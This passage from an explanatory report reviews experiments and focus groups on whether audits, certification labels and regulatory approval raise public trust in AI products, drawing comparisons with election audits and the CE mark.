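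People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Having the government in charge instead of companies made only about a quarter as much difference. People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government oversight, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred company oversight. The experiment measured which policies people wanted, not whether they would trust an AI product. It also did not offer independent auditors as a third choice, so it provides little evidence of how people would rate the private auditors that Illinois will require.

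### External standards and openness

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) compared outside rules with other reasons to trust a company. In an online experiment, 600 people in Singapore graded short descriptions of AI companies. A company got a higher grade if it followed national or international standards instead of its own. But the gain from international standards was about a third of the gain from fully explaining how its technology worked, and about two-fifths of the gain from considering the technology's benefits for society and listening to customers.

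How well the technology coped with complex situations hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that people assumed it would work well enough for their own simple needs. Public trust may therefore be a poor way to judge an audit, since people may care more about a company's openness than about the faults an auditor is best placed to find. However, the descriptions did not mention anyone checking whether the company followed the standards, so the experiment tested outside rules rather than outside review.

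### What patients want to know

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested several kinds of review on the same label. They showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. For each pair, the patients chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each piece of information added to a device's chance of being chosen.

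| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, instead of no mention of it | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy, instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Results checked by the patient's doctor or other provider, instead of no mention | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care, instead of no mention | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing, instead of having to opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
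| Endorsement by medical experts, instead of no mention | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation, instead of internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety auditing, instead of reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Regulatory approval raised trust more than anything else on the label, but three other things mattered more when patients chose a device to use. A patient may trust an approved device and still prefer one whose results a doctor will check. The timing of safety audits made no detectable difference. Both versions of the label's line about audits described some auditing, so the result does not show whether patients care if a device is audited at all.

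Approval may raise trust less among the general public than it did on average in this sample. The patients came from a register of research volunteers, and 78 per cent of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Approval raised trust by 25 points among patients who found health information easy to read, but only 14 points among those who found it harder. It also raised trust more among patients who had seen a doctor for a check-up in the past year.

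### How an audit is run

Research on elections separates the effect of having an audit from the effect of how it is done. Many American states recount a sample of ballots after an election to check the result. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a working paper by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), tested how reading about such audits affected the confidence of 2,000 Americans. People who read that an audit had confirmed the winner of a presidential election were no more confident in the result than people who had not read about an audit. Those who also learned how far the recount differed from the original count, by either 0.02 or 1 per cent, were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but no more confident that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

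The researchers then asked people to choose between pairs of counties whose audits differed in six ways. Publishing the results rather than withholding them raised confidence most. Checking more ballots also raised it, as did using an outside contractor instead of election officials. The number of miscounted ballots the audit found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that how an audit is run matters much more for confidence than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors.

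An AI audit can't confirm a result the way an election audit confirms the winner, so admitting small errors may be riskier for a vendor than for an election official. If openness matters as much for AI as for elections, letting companies redact their audit reports could reduce the trust that the audits create. The finding on small errors could also be useful to auditors, because a report with a few minor faults may alarm people less than vendors expect.

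Outside reviewers can become politically divisive. Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. The researchers link this to disputed reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired the reviewers. A government that chose AI auditors for their political loyalty could lose its opponents' trust in the same way.

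British focus groups also cared about who checked AI systems. The UK government commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), in which 35 people each took part in two discussions. "Assurance" here covers audits, tests and other ways of showing that an AI system is trustworthy. Participants wanted an independent, expert body to do it and distrusted developers that checked their own work. They generally liked certification because it spared them the details.

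Assurance did not always determine whether participants trusted a system. They trusted face recognition to unlock a phone without knowing whether anyone had tested it, but many would not ride in a driverless car, even a tested one, until they had seen other people use it safely. The phrase "safety testing" reassured people, while "bias audit", the term used for New York City's audits, struck many as jargon. One participant said it "sounds like a checklist". Many also did not see how a computer program could be biased, so they had little reason to value a check for bias. The study had only 35 participants, so it can suggest reasons for trust and distrust but cannot show how common they are.

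### From survey answers to behaviour

None of these studies tracks public trust before and after a real audit requirement takes effect. They measure what people say about products they have just read about, which may differ from what they do. For example, de Almeida and colleagues asked people whether they would use systems like MyJob, but applicants usually cannot choose the software an employer uses. They can only choose whether to apply, and someone who needs the money may apply whatever they think of the software.

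Scharowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that people behave in real life much as they do in imagined scenarios. Even so, researchers running experiments make sure that participants notice the label. De Almeida and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check, while real customers may scroll past a label. People in the British focus groups said they usually judged products by brand, friends' recommendations and how well made they looked. A label from an unknown organisation would compete with these.

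Because the labels in these experiments were also invented, participants had never seen a labelled product harm anyone. A real label will eventually appear on a product that does. Foreign regulators stopped relying on American approval of the 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed, and a single AI scandal could likewise damage trust in even the safe products with the same label. But a label that people had known for years without a scandal might earn more trust than an invented one.

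Labels can also lose their meaning through misuse and confusion. Scharowski and colleagues point to the CE mark, which some manufacturers put on products that do not meet EU standards. Other organisations responded with extra quality labels, which added to the confusion. Each experiment used one label design at a time, so none tested how people would react to several products with competing AI labels.

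Researchers could use ChatGPT's first audit under the EU's Digital Services Act to study whether outside review raises trust. They could ask Europeans how much they trust ChatGPT before and after the auditor's report appears, and ask the same questions about a chatbot that has no such audit. Comparing the two changes would help remove the effect of general shifts in opinion about AI. However, ChatGPT's other new duties will start at about the same time, which could also affect trust, and many users may never hear about the report.

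### Trust that a product has not earned

The label experiments show that a label can raise trust, but not that it raises trust in products that deserve it. A label made people more confident in MyJob's competence at judging applicants, even though MyJob did not exist. They would presumably have responded the same way to a label on a biased system with a careless auditor.

In the patients' choices, regulatory approval raised trust seven times as much as external validation, which checks whether an AI works on patients other than those its developer tested it on. But a 510(k) clearance, the usual authorization for AI devices, does not show that a device helps patients, so taking approval as proof of a health benefit would be another case of the expectation gap.

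Some of the Swiss interviewees told Scharowski and colleagues that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". Interviewees also misunderstood parts of the label. Only 2 of the 12 thought that the definition of "fair user interaction", one of its four categories, matched what they had expected. In the later survey, 55 per cent of respondents agreed that the label dealt with their concerns about AI. The researchers recommend putting performance measures on the label or publishing them alongside it.

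Even a useful audit could do harm if it made people less careful. In an invented example, 1,000 people are split equally among 100 AI products, 20 of which are faulty. Each faulty product gives each of its users one piece of dangerous advice, so 200 people receive it. Without audit labels, people are wary and spot 60 per cent of the bad advice, so 80 people follow it.

An audit then catches half of the faulty products. The other 10 and the 80 sound ones receive a label, and everyone switches to a labelled product. Only about 111 people now receive dangerous advice. If they stay as careful as before, only 44 follow it. But if the label makes them less careful, so that they spot only 20 per cent of the dangerous advice, 89 follow it, which is more than before the audit.

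It is unknown whether real labels make people this careless, because the experiments gave participants no mistakes to catch. A better test would use working AI systems, some known to be accurate and some known to be inaccurate, and label some of each. Researchers could then count how often people followed bad advice, instead of asking how much they trusted the system.
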